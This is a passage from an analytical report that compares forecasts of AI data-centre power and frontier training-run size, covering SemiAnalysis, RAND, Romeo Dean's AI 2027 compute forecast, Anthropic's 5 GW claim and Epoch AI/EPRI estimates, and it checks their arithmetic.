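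Even well-funded projects face other obstacles. Oracle planned to power a campus in New Mexico for OpenAI with on-site gas turbines, then switched to fuel cells after problems with the turbines' air-pollution permits. The fuel cells still need gas, and Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that the only workable pipeline route requires a full federal review. They now expect first power in 2029, whereas Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* reports that Tim Hade, an executive at the energy company Voltus, rejects the 40 GW forecast. He considers its timeline a fantasy and expects more from data centres that cut their consumption when the grid is short of power. Voltus has a commercial interest in that solution, but a 13-fold increase in two years would be difficult for an industry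 that is still learning to run power plants.

### How much of it is for training

SemiAnalysis sells a breakdown of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity into training and inference, building by building. It has published much less about the industry-wide split. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected inference to overtake training eventually. In January 2026, according to a summary in TBPN Digest, Eliahou Ontiveros said that training still used most of AI's power and was growing at about the same rate as inference. The summary gives no percentages.

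"Training" in this sense probably includes experiments and smaller models, so giant runs would get much less than half of SemiAnalysis's total. OpenAI held 10–15% of the industry's chips at the end of 2025. If a company with that share gave its largest run about 15% of its own chips, 80 GW in 2028 would support a run of 1.2 to 1.8 GW (own arithmetic). A company that bought a bigger share of the industry's chips, or postponed its experiments, could do a much larger run.

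### RAND's extrapolation from chip production

The American research organisation RAND forecast both quantities in January 2025, in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a report by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. The report assumed that the recent growth in the supply of AI chips would continue and calculated how much power the chips would need, rather than counting buildings.

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a summary for its newsletter, forecasts that the world's AI data centres will need 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. Anthropic reports the forecast for 2028 as 117 GW. By this report's calculation, demand would grow about 1.7-fold a year. For comparison, all the world's data centres had a capacity of 88 GW in 2022.

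RAND's 117 GW is 46% higher than SemiAnalysis's 80 GW for the same year, but the real difference is probably smaller because SemiAnalysis counts only critical IT power. With the overhead ratio of 1.25 from SemiAnalysis's own example, 80 GW becomes 100 GW of facility power (own arithmetic). If RAND's figure includes cooling, it is 17% higher than that.

The two forecasts roughly agree, but that is not strong evidence that both are right, because both start from the supply of AI chips. If manufacturers ship fewer chips than expected, both will be too high.

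Pilz and colleagues extrapolate chip supply to get RAND's industry-wide forecast of 327 GW, but they extrapolate the computation used in training to get the forecast for a single site. If that computation keeps growing at its recent rate, training could require up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, which reproduces the RAND report's main findings. The 8 GW figure therefore does not depend on an assumption about the largest run's share of the industry total.

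The largest site's share of the world's AI capacity would rise from 0.9% in 2028 to 2.4% in 2030, because its power grows 2.8-fold a year while the industry's grows 1.7-fold (own arithmetic). A developer would have to concentrate chips in one place much faster than the industry as a whole acquires them, though RAND notes that it could instead spread a run over several locations.

A third extrapolation, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which Pilz also led, gives a similar answer. It finds that the power requirements of the largest AI supercomputers have doubled every year and projects about 9 GW for the largest in 2030. The paper describes 2 GW as feasible in 2028, twice RAND's figure, but predicts that a 9 GW system will face severe difficulties with permits and equipment, so companies may use several sites instead. RAND's projected growth from 1 GW in 2028 to 8 GW in 2030 looks too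 steep compared with this steady doubling, although the two forecasts for 2030 are close.

RAND's industry total of 327 GW, by contrast, now looks less extreme than it did in early 2025, when it was several times what visible construction could support. On the reading given above, SemiAnalysis now expects roughly 236 GW of additions in the United States alone between 2026 and 2030. The two figures are now similar in size, although RAND's covers AI worldwide and SemiAnalysis's covers all data centres in one country.

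### What outsiders cannot check

SemiAnalysis's calculation is harder to examine than RAND's, which anyone can redo with a different growth rate. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre and energy models as Excel workbooks, separately from its newsletter, and Knuhtsen and colleagues admit that "the full stack is not disclosed publicly". A reader without a subscription can see a few totals, but not which sites make up the 84 GW, how likely SemiAnalysis thinks each one is, or what it assumes about chips nobody has designed yet. The division of buildings into training and inference is equally hard to check, because photographs of cooling towers don't show what the servers are computing.

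SemiAnalysis publishes some evidence of its accuracy. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for the North American data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers build and lease out. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and this one could not yet be checked because the year was not over. They also say they correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but in June that prediction could be compared only with CoreWeave's own guidance. The several delays they list as having spotted before the companies announced them are better evidence, but SemiAnalysis, which sells the forecasts, chose these examples and does not list its misses.

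SemiAnalysis's customers include cloud companies and equipment makers, who know a good deal about their own sites and would presumably stop paying for a model that got those sites wrong. That is some reason to trust the near-term figures, but less reason to trust those for 2030, which customers cannot yet check against completed data centres.

The research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW of new US data centres in 2026, with only 5 GW under construction. News reports took this to mean that half the year's capacity would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. They are probably right that Sightline missed many sites, since its list seems to consist largely of publicly announced projects, but the full count that would settle the matter is behind the paywall.

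Epoch AI's public estimate is also lower. *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that AI data centres in the United States will use 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. SemiAnalysis projected 28 GW by the end of 2026, according to a summary of its posts by the aggregator PulseAugur. Together with the 56 GW for 2028, that implies about 40 GW at the end of 2027 (own arithmetic), which is a third more than the top of Epoch AI's range and twice the bottom. Outsiders cannot tell whether SemiAnalysis has found more sites, expects builders to finish them sooner, or assigns more megawatts to each.

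## The compute forecast behind AI 2027

Unlike SemiAnalysis, which sells most of its inputs, Romeo Dean published his in *Compute Forecast* (2025), so anyone can follow the calculation from the chip factories to a single training run. Dean wrote it as a supplement to *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario he co-wrote with Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and by the end of the year a fictional American company called OpenBrain has superintelligence.

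Dean multiplies three quantities: the world's stock of AI chips, the leading company's share of that stock, and the share of its chips that the company uses for training. He forecasts about 60 GW for all AI data centres in December 2027 and about 10 GW for the leading company. Its training runs would use only 1 to 2 GW of the 10 GW (own arithmetic).

### The world's stock of chips

Dean estimates that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and expects 100 million by December 2027, growth of about 2.25-fold a year. He leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

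| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of AI chips, in H100-sized pieces | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Performance per piece (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock in H100-equivalents | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
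| Data-centre power per H100-equivalent | 1,300 W | 1,000 W | 750 W | 700 W | 550 W |
| Power for all AI data centres | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The third row is the product of the first two. Dean measures output by silicon area because new chips often get part of their speed from being bigger, and a bigger chip uses more of a factory's capacity.

Dean expects chip performance per unit of area to improve 1.35-fold a year, a historical trend that he takes from Epoch AI and checks against Nvidia's plans. He expects Rubin, the generation due to be in wide use in 2027, to be six times as fast as an H100 on 2.4 times the area. That is a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year. He also expects Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor, Blackwell, but the factors he gives multiply to only 2.2 (own arithmetic). They are a chip 1.2 times as large,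 a 1.7-fold gain from a newer manufacturing process and a 1.1-fold gain from everything else.

In Dean's forecast, chip output grows 1.65-fold a year, and silicon wafer production is not the main bottleneck, at least until 2027. He estimates that TSMC's two most advanced production lines could have made about 70 million H100-sized chips in 2023, and that AI used around 3% of that capacity. The 25 million chips in his table for 2027 would take up 36% of the 2023 capacity (own arithmetic), and TSMC is expanding.

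The tighter limits are advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the same two that worried Aschenbrenner. Advanced packaging connects a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory consists of several precisely stacked memory chips. Capacity for both grew about 2.5-fold in 2024. TSMC then planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and the main memory supplier, SK Hynix, projected a similar increase in demand. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year, but he divides that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. The result is almost exactly the growth the manufacturers had announced, so his forecast would change little if they only met their own plans.

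Dean expects a wafer shortage after 2027 to slow growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If performance per area kept improving at the old rate, the computing power of each year's new chips would grow about 1.7-fold instead of 2.2-fold (own arithmetic). Dean gives no figure for 2030.

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents across all the world's AI companies matches Aschenbrenner's figure for a single cluster in 2030. Dean treats their price more consistently than Aschenbrenner does. He expects the cost of an H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027, but its power use falls too. The cost per gigawatt therefore stays between $27 billion and $33 billion (own arithmetic), close to Epoch AI's $30 billion. He expects world spending on AI data centres to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

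### One company's share

To illustrate the next step, Dean supposes that OpenAI is still the leading company in 2027. He infers how many chips it has from its spending. In a comment on an earlier estimate, posted under the username romeo, he calculates that $6 billion a year rents about 274,000 H100s around the clock at $2.50 an hour per chip. For the forecast he uses an average of 250,000 during 2024 and 460,000 at the end of the year, or about 5% of the world's stock.

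By the end of 2027, he expects each of the two or three largest AI developers to use 15–20% of the stock. The leading company would then have about 40 times the computing power it had three years earlier. Most of that increase would come from tenfold growth in the world's chips, and the rest from a fourfold rise in the company's share.

Dean gives several reasons for such concentration. Microsoft and Amazon buy more chips because OpenAI and Anthropic want to rent them. Google and Meta increase the share of their AI chips used to develop general-purpose AI from only about 30% in 2024 to 90% and 80% respectively. From late 2026 the leading company also builds its own data centres, spending about $90 billion to acquire 6% of the world's AI computing power. The share held by American users outside the big developers falls from 23% to 11%, and the share held by users outside the United States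 and China falls from 18% to 11%.

This much computing requires a lot of revenue. Dean forecasts that the leading company's sales will rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, while its computing bill rises from $6 billion to $100 billion. When a commenter doubted the $140 billion, romeo replied that it was plausible if AI advanced as fast as in the scenario, and agreed that it would not be a good median forecast otherwise. The forecast for the company's share of the world's chips therefore depends more on fast AI progress than the forecast for the total stock does. However, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which is at least as much as Dean's 10 GW.

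### What the company does with its chips

Dean divides the leading company's fleet among six uses.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
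| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of text and other data. In post-training, developers improve the pretrained model, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successful attempts. Dean expects pretraining's share of the training budget to fall from 60% in 2024 to 40% in 2026, then to 10% in early 2027 and 5% by the end of that year.

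He therefore expects no large pretraining runs in 2027. By then, in the scenario, AI systems do much of the company's research, and it has more ideas than chips to test them on, so most of the new chips go to experiments. The company keeps post-training the large model it pretrained in 2026. It does not spread that work over more data centres, partly because it is wary of moving the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to more places. Dean gives the AI systems that do research only 6% of the fleet, because running more of them would leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

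The company uses more chips for training even as training's share of its chips falls. Twenty per cent of 15 million chips is 3 million, nearly twice the 1.6 million that the company uses for training in 2026 (own arithmetic).

Dean's 40% is high compared with the tenth of research computing that Denain and Wu attribute to final runs. The figures differ partly because Dean counts the company's attempts to scale up to its next generation of models, while Denain and Wu leave out unreleased models. But he then assigns the whole 40% to one model at a time, which gives a generous estimate of the largest run.

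### From Agent-0 to Agent-4

Dean calls OpenBrain's successive models Agent-0 to Agent-4. The table lists his inputs and totals, plus two columns calculated for this report that show the chips and power needed to train each model.

| Model | Training period | World stock | Company's share | Share of fleet on training | H100-equivalents in training (own arithmetic) | Power (own arithmetic) | FLOP |
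|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 240,000 | 0.24 GW | 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 650,000 | 0.5 GW | 4×10^27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 1.9 million | 1.3 GW | 2×10^28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 2.3 million | 1.3 GW | +10^28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 2.9 million | 1.6 GW | +10^28 |

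The plus signs mark further training on top of Agent-2, so the total behind Agent-4 is about 4×10^28 FLOP (own arithmetic).

Agent-2, the largest model the company trains from scratch, uses about 1.9 million H100-equivalents (38 million × 14% × 36%) for a year. Each performs 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and Dean assumes 30% utilisation in his yearly budgets. Over 31.6 million seconds, that comes to 1.8×10^28 FLOP (own arithmetic), which matches his rounded figure. This is about 50 times the computation that went into Grok 3, in the same number format. With 8-bit numbers, Dean would count 4×10^28 FLOP.

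Agent-2 needs about 1.3 GW at 700 watts per H100-equivalent, Dean's figure for 2026. RAND did not expect training to require 1 GW in one location until 2028. But Dean expects developers to spread their largest runs over perhaps two or three data centres, so his run need not be in one location.

The 1.3 GW is probably too low for the number of chips Dean gives. He allows 1,700 watts for each Blackwell chip, including its share of the data centre, or 680 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates about 830 watts per H100-equivalent for the same generation, before cooling. At that rate, Agent-2 would need 1.6 GW of critical IT power, or 1.9–2.2 GW of facility power after adding Epoch AI's overheads of 20–40% (own arithmetic).

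It is also an average over a year in which the company does different kinds of training. Suppose pretraining takes 40% of the computation, as in Dean's budget for 2026, and the company finishes it in four months. At Dean's 700 watts, pretraining would occupy 2.3 million H100-equivalents and 1.6 GW during those months. If only a tenth of the fleet worked on Agent-2, the run would need 530,000 H100-equivalents and less than 0.4 GW, and would total about 5×10^27 FLOP (all results calculated for this report). The share of the fleet that goes to one model affects the result far more than uncertainty about watts per chip.

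### A fleet of 100 million chips

One critic of AI 2027 wrote that OpenBrain would operate 100 million H100-equivalents by 2027 and draw 70 GW, but 100 million is Dean's figure for the entire world. A reader corrected the critic using the row for Agent-4, where the company has 18% of the world's 80 million H100-equivalents, or about 14 million. The reader put the company's power at 5.4 GW, which looks too low. At Dean's 550 watts each, 14 million H100-equivalents need about 8 GW (own arithmetic). Dean's summary gives about 10 GW for December, when the world's stock has grown further.

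The mistake overstates the company's power sevenfold. Using the 70 GW as the power of a training run would overstate that figure by a factor of more than 40, because training Agent-4 needs only about 1.6 GW (own arithmetic).

The power demand Dean actually forecasts would put little strain on the American electricity supply as a whole. He expects about 50 of the 60 GW to be in the United States, which would be around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity in 2027.

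### How much depends on the scenario

Dean describes his forecasts of production and distribution as relatively well informed and independent of the scenario. In his summary, he calls everything after that "far more conditional" on the rapid progress in AI 2027. In the section headings, however, he calls only the division of the fleet a best guess, and labels the section on training runs, cost and power an informed forecast.

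The summary describes the training-run table better, since the table takes its shares from the division of the fleet. For the first three models, however, Dean keeps training at or near the 40% he estimates for 2024, an assumption that doesn't depend on automated research. The low shares for Agent-3 and Agent-4 come from the scenario. If humans still did the research and the company kept 40% of its 15 million H100-equivalents on training in late 2027, it would have 6 million for training and need about 3.3 GW to run them (own arithmetic). Slower progress in AI could therefore mean larger training runs, if investors still paid for the same number of chips.

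Even the production forecast depends slightly on the scenario. Dean raises the performance of chips made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100's because he expects AI to help design them. Without this increase, the year's output would be 55 million H100-equivalents instead of 60 million (own arithmetic), which hardly changes the total.

In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence when they published the scenario, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

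### Vladimir Nesov's objections

Vladimir Nesov, who published his own forecast in 2026, questioned the model's chips and dates soon after it came out. He expected Rubin to have twice Blackwell's performance, while Dean had written 2.4 times. Dean, writing as romeo, answered that his figure was also about 2 after adjusting for the larger chip. Their disagreement about chip size does not affect the world total, because Dean counts silicon by area and manufacturers would get more chips from each wafer if Rubin chips were smaller.

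Nesov thought that nobody would start training models on Rubin before late 2026, and that 2027 was much more likely. Dean agreed and said that his chart had the chips coming into use in early 2027. Nesov also calculated that no model finished in late 2026 could exceed about 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit. Dean agreed again, since an early version of Agent-2 would be at that level by then and would not reach 2×10^28 until the following March.

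They disagreed on this because Dean's curve rises smoothly, while Nesov expected growth to come in steps. In Nesov's view, there would be several months around the end of 2026 when companies had filled their Blackwell data centres and were still building the ones for Rubin. The difference has little effect on a forecast for 2030, but a company that grows in steps can appear well behind the curve just before it opens a large site.

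They came closest to disagreeing over 2027. Nvidia planned to release a much more powerful version of Rubin, Rubin Ultra, about a year after the original. Nesov argued that companies would therefore avoid buying too much of the original Rubin, and that a 4 GW system built with it would be "a bit sudden". Dean agreed, and said he had written the forecast before he knew of the plans for Rubin Ultra. But he added that this part of the forecast already reflected the scenario's intelligence explosion, in which companies need chips for experiments and for running AI researchers too urgently to wait a year for a better product.

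Nesov had linked 4 GW of Rubin chips to a model of about 4×10^28 FLOP in late 2027. The company in Dean's forecast reaches the same total with a smaller system because it trains Agent-2 further in two more rounds.

Announcements that mention Nvidia's GB200 are hard to convert into H100-equivalents because the name is used in two ways. It properly refers to a board with two Blackwell chips, worth about five H100s, but journalists and companies often use it for a single chip. A report of "100,000 GB200s" can therefore mean 250,000 or 500,000 H100-equivalents. Dean, who ran into this ambiguity in another discussion, calculated that the larger cluster could perform 2×10^27 FLOP in four months at 40% utilisation.

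### Later revisions

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has changed its views several times since April 2025. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It found compute growth mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow.

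They also appear to have lowered their forecast of the world total, judging by second-hand numbers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, reports that the spreadsheet behind the 2025 model gives 435 GW for the world's AI computing in 2030. That would be growth of about 1.9-fold a year from Dean's 62 GW, only slightly slower than the 2.1-fold he expects in 2027 (own arithmetic). Such growth is hard to reconcile with his statement that growth in chip output would drop to 1.25-fold.

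An earlier draft of Europe 2031 puts the AI Futures Project's updated forecast for 2030 at 300 GW, almost a third lower. The final version omits that figure but still cites the group's forthcoming work for somewhat slower growth, and it forecasts about 370 GW for 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It estimates that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, the chips they could make between 2026 and 2031 would need 390 to 430 GW, so a total of 370 GW would be possible with little to spare.

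In July 2026 the group published another scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It does not replace the 2025 forecast, because the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group adds that without the delay, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in that scenario, three years later than in AI 2027.

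Four months later they returned to the earlier date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level reached five months later in the AI 2027 scenario. All of them, including Dean, now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before METR's report, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

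The update gives little reason to raise Dean's forecast of the world's stock of AI compute in 2027, because faster research does not by itself produce more chip packaging or memory that year. But it does make the way he divides a company's fleet between uses that year more plausible. A company whose AI systems propose more experiments than it can run has good reason to use its new chips for experiments. Its training runs could then stay near the size of Agent-2's while its fleet grew to 10 GW.

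## Anthropic's claim of 5 gigawatts by 2028

Dean had to guess how a leading AI company would divide up its chips. Anthropic, one such company and the developer of the Claude models, published its own figures in *Build AI in America*, the July 2025 report that cites the SemiAnalysis and RAND totals. It anticipates using a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW data centre for one in 2028. The 2027 figure is at the top of Dean's range of 1 to 2 GW for a leading company's training that year. The 2028 figure is at least two and a half times what EPRI expects for that year.

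The forecast applies only "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential", and the report says the country is not on track to meet AI's energy needs by 2028. Anthropic was therefore describing what it would do if the government removed certain obstacles, which it expected to remain unless policy changed. The report's summary leaves out the condition and says only that Anthropic expects frontier training to require 5 GW data centres in 2028.

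Both figures describe a data centre, and a training run may not use all of one. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5 GW includes cooling. If it does, as data centre capacity usually does, the servers and network would get between 3.6 and 4.2 GW (calculated here from Epoch AI's overheads of 20–40%).

### From one run to 50 GW

Anthropic assumes that a handful of American companies will each need a similar data centre for their most advanced runs. It concludes that frontier training will require 20–25 GW in 2028, spread over several locations, which at 5 GW each means four or five companies. If only one of them used 5 GW for a run and the others used 2 GW, the total would be 11 to 13 GW (own arithmetic).

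Anthropic bases its figure of at least 50 GW for all American AI on outside forecasts for 2028, rather than adding inference to this total. SemiAnalysis forecasts 56 GW for the United States, RAND forecasts 117 GW for the world, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimates that American data centres of all kinds will use 74 to 132 GW. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data-centre power, so its share of RAND's total would be a little over 50 GW.

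The two calculations roughly agree. Anthropic reports that many people expect inference to use at least as much power as training, and doubling the 20–25 GW for training gives 40–50 GW. But this leaves no power for experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Either the total would have to be well above 50 GW, which is consistent with "at least as much", or the companies would use their giant data centres for experiments between training runs.

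### What changed between March and July

Anthropic had given an earlier date four months before. In its 6 March 2025 response to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require "networked computing clusters drawing approximately five gigawatts of power". It attached no condition about energy policy.

| Date | Power for one training run | Power for AI in the United States |
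|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5 GW by 2027 | A proposed target of 50 GW of new capacity by 2027 |
| July 2025 | 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028, if the country removes its energy obstacles | At least 50 GW in total by 2028 |
| February 2026 | "Gigawatts", soon | At least 50 GW over the next several years |

Between March and July, Anthropic moved its forecast of a 5 GW training run from 2027 to 2028 and cut its 2027 figure by 60%, to 2 GW. It did not explain the revision, or mention it in the part of the July report that gives the new figures. It also changed its description of the hardware from networked clusters to a data centre. "Networked" could mean several sites, although even a training cluster at one site is networked.

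EPRI's white paper came out in August 2025, a month after the revision, but it uses the March figure. It interprets "networked" as "distributed" and lists a 5 GW distributed cluster for 2027 under Anthropic's name, in a table of data centres that companies are operating, building or planning. The entry notes that Anthropic had no concrete plan for one and that reaching that size by 2027 would require much faster growth than the historical trend. Even so, the table makes a projection about frontier models in general look like an Anthropic construction project.

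### The evidence

Anthropic says its own projections match those of leading AI developers and other experts, who expect that training one state-of-the-art model will require a 5 GW data centre by 2028–2030. It has not published those projections. It also does not give the number of FLOP, the type or number of chips, the run length or the utilisation, so outsiders cannot tell which of these changed between March and July.

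For the views of leading developers, it cites DLA Piper's *Powering AI data centers* (2024), a law firm's article about energy policy. The article says that leading AI companies expect to need data centres of up to 5 GW, but it doesn't name the companies, give a date, or say that one training run would fill a data centre.

The sentence may describe only one company. Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024) reported that OpenAI had given officials a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centres in several states. OpenAI shared the document after a White House meeting on AI and energy, and DLA Piper's article discusses a similar meeting.

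The expert source, an October 2024 report by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is better because it explains its reasoning. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers can achieve some of that growth without building bigger clusters. For example, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but its cluster was only six times as fast. OpenAI made up the difference by training for 95 days instead of 15 and raising utilisation from 20% to 33%.

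IFP calculates that higher utilisation and longer runs can provide at most another 11-fold gain. Perfect utilisation, which nobody can reach, would contribute a factor of 2.5. Longer runs would contribute a factor of 4.4, because beyond about 14 months a company would do better to start later with improved chips and software. With computation growing fivefold a year, an 11-fold gain would last 18 months. From this and from companies' plans at the time, IFP concludes that the largest clusters will have around a million chips and need about 5 GW by 2030. It expects them to span several data centres.

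A million chips would need 5 gigawatts only if each used 5 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Grok 3's H100s used about 1.5 kilowatts each, so a million of them would need 1.5 GW (own arithmetic). Newer chips use more power, so 5 kilowatts is possible by 2030, but the estimate is clearly rough.

IFP's own forecast is for 2030, the late end of Anthropic's range. The early end, 2028, seems to come from a reported Microsoft and OpenAI plan for a single supercomputer of up to 5 GW, which IFP says they could deploy as soon as that year. By August 2025, EPRI listed this project as possibly cancelled, with the first phase due in 2028 and the full 5 GW in 2030. The outside evidence for 5 GW in 2028 is therefore an undated remark, which may have come from OpenAI, and an OpenAI project that was already in doubt.

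### Inside knowledge and lobbying

Anthropic may still be right, because it has information that its sources lack. It decides how large its own runs will be, has unpublished research on how much models improve with more computation, and negotiates with the companies that build its data centres. Its figure for 2027 also matches Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana. EPRI lists 450 MW there for 2025 and an undated expansion to 2.2 GW, but no comparable Anthropic site for a 5 GW run. Anthropic's knowledge of its own plans is less useful for the 20–25 GW total, most of which depends on its competitors.

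The report is also a piece of lobbying, in which Anthropic asks the government to speed up environmental reviews, offer federal land for data centres and get power lines approved faster. Anthropic estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes up to two years to build, so a company that wants to use one in 2028 needs its permits by 2026. If nobody needed 5 GW until 2030, companies could get their permits as late as 2028, and the case for urgent action would be much weaker.

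The delays that Anthropic describes also make its date hard to meet. New power plants typically wait four to six years for permission to connect to the grid. A plant that applied when the report came out would connect between mid-2029 and mid-2031 (own arithmetic). Developers have since avoided some of this delay by building power plants on site, so the 5 GW run may depend less on federal reform than Anthropic suggested.

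The revision suggests that Anthropic wasn't only after an alarming number. It could have kept 5 GW in 2027, but it published a lower figure for that year in a longer document with the same purpose. The 5 GW figure for 2028 probably describes what Anthropic wanted to be able to do if power were available. That makes it useful evidence of the company's ambitions, but it is not a median forecast and is weak evidence of how likely the run is.

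### Statements since then

Anthropic's public wording has become vaguer. *Covering electricity price increases*, its February 2026 statement about household electricity bills, says that training one frontier model "will soon require gigawatts of power", without giving a number or a year. This is consistent with the July forecast, and Anthropic would not necessarily repeat that forecast in a statement meant to reassure electricity customers. The vaguer wording is therefore at most weak evidence that the company had become less sure of the date.

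The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 GW of computing in 2026 and that the amount was growing about threefold a year. Doing the sums in his head, he estimated 30–40 GW for 2027, perhaps 100 GW for 2028 and something like 300 GW for 2029. If these are yearly additions, as his wording suggests, the industry would add 140–155 GW from 2026 through 2028 (own arithmetic), more than RAND's total for 2028.

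Amodei may have mixed up computation and power. Later in the interview he said "compute" was growing threefold a year. If he meant computation, and chips deliver 40% more computation per watt each year, power grows only about 2.1-fold a year. The additions would then be 46–69 GW in 2028, compared with his 100 GW, and about 100–150 GW in 2029, compared with his 300 GW (own arithmetic).

He did not say how large a training run would be, but he explained what limits one. In his simplified example, a company uses half its computing for training and half for serving customers. The training half seems to include experiments, since he also calls it research. Increasing that share from 50% to 70% would make the next model's training only 1.4 times larger, and he thinks the money would often be better spent elsewhere. He also expects spending on each new model to level off eventually, because computing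 cannot keep tripling in an economy that grows far more slowly.

The July report's condition concerned only energy, but in the interview Amodei was more worried about paying for computing that customers turn out not to need. A company has to order its data centres a year or two in advance, and he said that overestimating revenue growth by a year could bankrupt it. He put the cost of a gigawatt at $10–15 billion a year. At that rate, a 5 GW data centre would cost $50–75 billion a year, and a four-month training run that used all of it would cost $17–25 billion (own arithmetic). Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. By the middle of the year it had passed $47 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. That growth makes such a site much more plausible, though it would still be a very large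 financial risk.

Amodei refused to give figures for Anthropic. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the company might have 10 GW by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of $100 billion a year, in a market worth $200 billion, Amodei replied that "these numbers are too small", without saying which ones. If he meant the 10 GW, Anthropic was planning to expand very rapidly. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, speaking on the same podcast, put its whole fleet at less than 2 GW at the start of 2026. By that estimate, the 2 GW run that Anthropic anticipated for 2027 would need more power than the company had in total a year earlier.

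Anthropic has since arranged for much more computing capacity. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports agreements for up to 5 GW from Amazon and 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. Both 5 GW figures are for Anthropic's fleet, not for one training run.

Together with the nearly 2 GW it already had, the Amazon and Google agreements would give Anthropic about 12 GW. Its largest run would get 1.8 GW if it used 15% of that capacity, or 4.8 GW if it used the 40% that Dean assumes for training (own arithmetic). A 5 GW run in 2028 is therefore possible with roughly the capacity Anthropic has ordered, but only if nearly all of it arrives in time and Anthropic gives one model a far larger share of its chips than OpenAI appears to have done in 2024.

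## Epoch AI and EPRI's estimate of 4 to 16 gigawatts

EPRI's white paper of August 2025 forecasts that the largest training run will need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. Joshua You and David Owen led the work at Epoch AI. The paper sets out its inputs and method and links to the code, whereas Anthropic gave its 5 GW figure without a calculation.

They use the same division as in EPRI's example of past growth, but with forecasts for computation, run length and hardware efficiency. With the middle value of each input, power grows about 2.6-fold a year:

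4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.425) ≈ 2.6

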